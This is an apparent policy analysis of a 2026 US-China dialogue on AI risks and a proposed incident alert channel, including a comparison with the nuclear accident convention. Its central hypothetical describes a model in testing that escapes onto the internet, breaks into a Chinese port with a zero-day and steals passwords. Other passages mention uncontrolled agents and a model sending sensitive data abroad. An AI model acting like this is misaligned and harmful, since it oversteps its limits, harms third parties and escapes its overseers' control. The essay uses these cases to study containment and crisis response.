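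The American and Chinese texts differed in two small ways. The American text set the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text set it "in November". The American text also used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this name. However, the Chinese text still used "AI". This probably has no practical effect, but it is a bad sign if officials cannot agree on a name for the technology they are supposed to warn each other about.

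On 28 September, Beijing publicly called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

A week after the announcement, Bessent told Axios that he "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, although both governments had already announced one. Axios may have recorded the interview earlier, or the leaders may have agreed only that a channel should exist and left the procedure to their officials. The second explanation fits what happened afterwards.

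The interview, which Brown (2026) described in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, also gives the fullest American account of what the September talks covered: AI agents that nobody controls, and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought China had not realised how powerful its own open-weight models were. He said an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped change minds in Beijing. China has not confirmed this, but the motive is plausible, because a government that wants tight control over information has reason to worry about a model that sends it abroad.

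### What the leaders settled in Shenzhen

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them. A direct channel would also let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", according to the summary of the speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

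Sharing methods for testing models could prevent accidents, while an alert channel would only report them. But the US government keeps its test of models' hacking skills classified, and Bessent did not explain what American officials could show their Chinese counterparts.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Pacific leaders had gathered for the APEC summit. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and for AI to stay under human control. It also reports that Trump called for stronger cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The readout does not mention the alert channel, the dialogue agreed in September or hacking by AI.

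Details from the American side came from interviews. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation intended to control or suppress the technology.

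On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would be broader than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted human control in general but did not report a specific military commitment, so the claim that he made one rests on Bessent's account.

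Even on that account, the commitment would not restrict much hacking. China's civilian intelligence service is not part of its military, and spies who steal files and contractors who search for flaws are not carrying out major military operations in the usual sense. The commitment could cover a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid during a war, but a person could satisfy it by approving the operation and leaving the rest to AI agents, much as the operators did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

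The leaders therefore left Shenzhen with a shared principle about human control and the agreement they already had in September. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent said the alert channel was working or the meeting counted as the dialogue session promised for November. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an alert channel needs

Some people have compared the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline let the two leaders exchange messages during an emergency both already knew about. Using an AI channel is harder because one government may have to tell the other about a problem the other has not noticed.

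A closer model is the international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. The United States and China both belong to the convention. The table compares the convention with what officials have made public about the AI channel.

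| Question | Nuclear accident convention | AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What must a country report? | An accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country | "Serious incidents" involving its models, with no definition |
| How quickly? | Immediately | "Promptly", in Bessent's description |
| What must it say? | What happened, when and where, followed by technical details | No public rule |
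| Who answers? | Named contact points, available at all times | No public answer |
| What if the other country asks for more? | It must reply promptly, as far as it reasonably can | No public rule |

The threshold matters because AI companies see attempts to misuse their models every day. If each side reported every attempt, officials would stop reading the alerts, but if each side reported only disasters, most alerts would come too late to help. A workable rule might require an alert when a model has entered a system in the other country without permission, or when its developer can no longer stop it. Either test would be easier to apply than "serious".

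Named staff matter because attacks can happen at any hour, and the officials who negotiated the channel deal mainly with economics. Neither the US Treasury nor He Lifeng's office can disconnect a Chinese server. An alert has to reach a national response team quickly, with enough technical detail for the team to find the intruder. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

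Without a duty to act, either side can ignore the channel when relations are worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call with the US defence secretary, although a telephone link had connected the two militaries for about 15 years.

### If a model escaped into a Chinese network

Suppose a Californian company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a Friday evening. A set-up error leaves the model connected to the internet, as has happened in tests at several laboratories. The model mistakes a port operator in Ningbo for its practice target, breaks in through a zero-day and begins to copy passwords.

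The US government has to learn of the accident before it can tell Beijing. Executive Order 14409 does not require the company to report the accident, and the company may not notice it for days. Nothing published about the channel requires either government to make its developers report such accidents, so Washington could keep its promise to Beijing and still not tell it about an accident, because Washington itself had not been told.

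If the company calls CAISI on Sunday, officials must decide whether the incident is serious. The model has stolen passwords but has not stopped any cranes. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, which might include a break-in at a major port. By November he spoke only of "serious incidents", and an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could decide that this one did not qualify.

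If they send an alert, they have to decide how much to disclose. The port needs to know which machines the model entered and how. But a full explanation would include the zero-day, which Chinese intelligence could use against American companies until the software's maker released a patch. Washington could withhold the flaw and send only the internet addresses the model used. That would help the port find this intrusion but not prevent another through the same flaw. The announced terms do not cover this choice, which would arise in almost any incident involving a capable model.

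Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The port's records would show an American address, a skilled break-in and stolen passwords, much as they would after an NSA operation. An American official could truthfully call it an accident, but an official covering for a failed spying operation would say the same. Logs from the test would help, because they would show the company's instructions to the model. But they might also reveal a lot about an unreleased model, and the company might not want to give them to the Chinese government.

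The port's own staff might find the intruder first. Beijing might then want to ask whether the model was American and demand that someone stop it. Bessent described a channel for each country to warn the other about its own models. He has not said whether the victim can use it to ask questions or whether the other side must answer. The channel could even make things worse, because Chinese officials who had received no warning might take the silence as a sign that the attack was deliberate, when the company had not noticed it yet.

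The arrangement is even less suited to open-weight models. A channel for alerts can help with accidents at companies that monitor their own models, but it offers little protection against someone with a downloaded copy. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether the attack would count as an incident involving one of China's models. Moonshot could not see what the gang was doing, so Beijing would have nothing to report. Yet Bessent's main worry in October was that people anywhere could use powerful Chinese models "without guardrails".

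### Arguments about the talks

Authors at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favour a narrow technical exchange between the two countries, because specialists can compare methods without their governments first settling disputes over Taiwan or trade. The best subject might be containment, which means keeping a model off the internet during testing and detecting when it gets out. Better containment in a Chinese laboratory makes Americans safer and gives China no new way to attack them. Exchanging tests of hacking skill would be riskier, because a developer can use a good test to train a model to hack better.

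Carnegie Endowment authors want the two governments to tackle the risks they share. Both countries have banks and hospitals that criminals could attack with AI, and they use much of the same software. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. But a government's own spies may want to use the same flaws as criminals. China and the United States could therefore agree more easily to warn each other about a gang than about a flaw that one of their agencies was exploiting.

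Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, put more weight on regular contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, they think that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The Geneva meeting supports their concern, since it was a single meeting and left no working relationship behind. But regular contact was not enough after the 2015 agreement, which broke down even though the two governments held several rounds of talks on cybercrime.

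Sceptics of the talks object that neither side can verify a promise about hacking. Inspectors cannot count copies of a model the way they count missiles, or search every computer that might hold an exploit. An intelligence service can also hire contractors and deny knowing them. This is a good argument against relying on a general ban on AI-assisted attacks, and the 2015 understanding supports it.

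It is weaker against an alert channel, because some failures to report would eventually come to light. If a company in Ningbo found an American model in its network and the developer later admitted the accident, Beijing could check whether and when it had received a warning. Neither side would catch every violation, but each could learn whether the other usually reported the incidents that became public. A rule with a clear threshold would be easier to check than one that left "serious" undefined.

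Bessent argues that the talks depend on the United States staying ahead, because China takes the subject seriously when it faces a stronger competitor. After Shenzhen he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The first claim has some merit, since Chinese officials became more interested in American models after Mythos Preview, and a government that feared nothing from the other side would have little reason to negotiate.

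But in October Bessent himself gave another reason for China's interest, saying that Beijing had discovered how dangerous its own models were. That reason would remain if China caught up. The lead is also a poor defence unless someone uses it to fix American systems, as Bessent seemed to accept when he told Axios that the country needed to "start worrying more about resilience and defense".

China objects that Washington asks for cooperation while trying to hold China back. Its delegation complained of this in Geneva in 2024, and Chen Yixin's September article also objected to American technology controls. Similarly, Chinese commentators dislike closed models because a few American companies decide which countries can use them. Washington answered neither complaint in 2026. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According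 to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

American officials can reply that the chips would help China train the models they worry about. They have no reason to give up the controls in return for an alert channel. But the two countries could agree on a threshold for alerts and name their contact points without a deal on chips. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline while both were still building nuclear weapons, because each wanted to avoid an accidental war.
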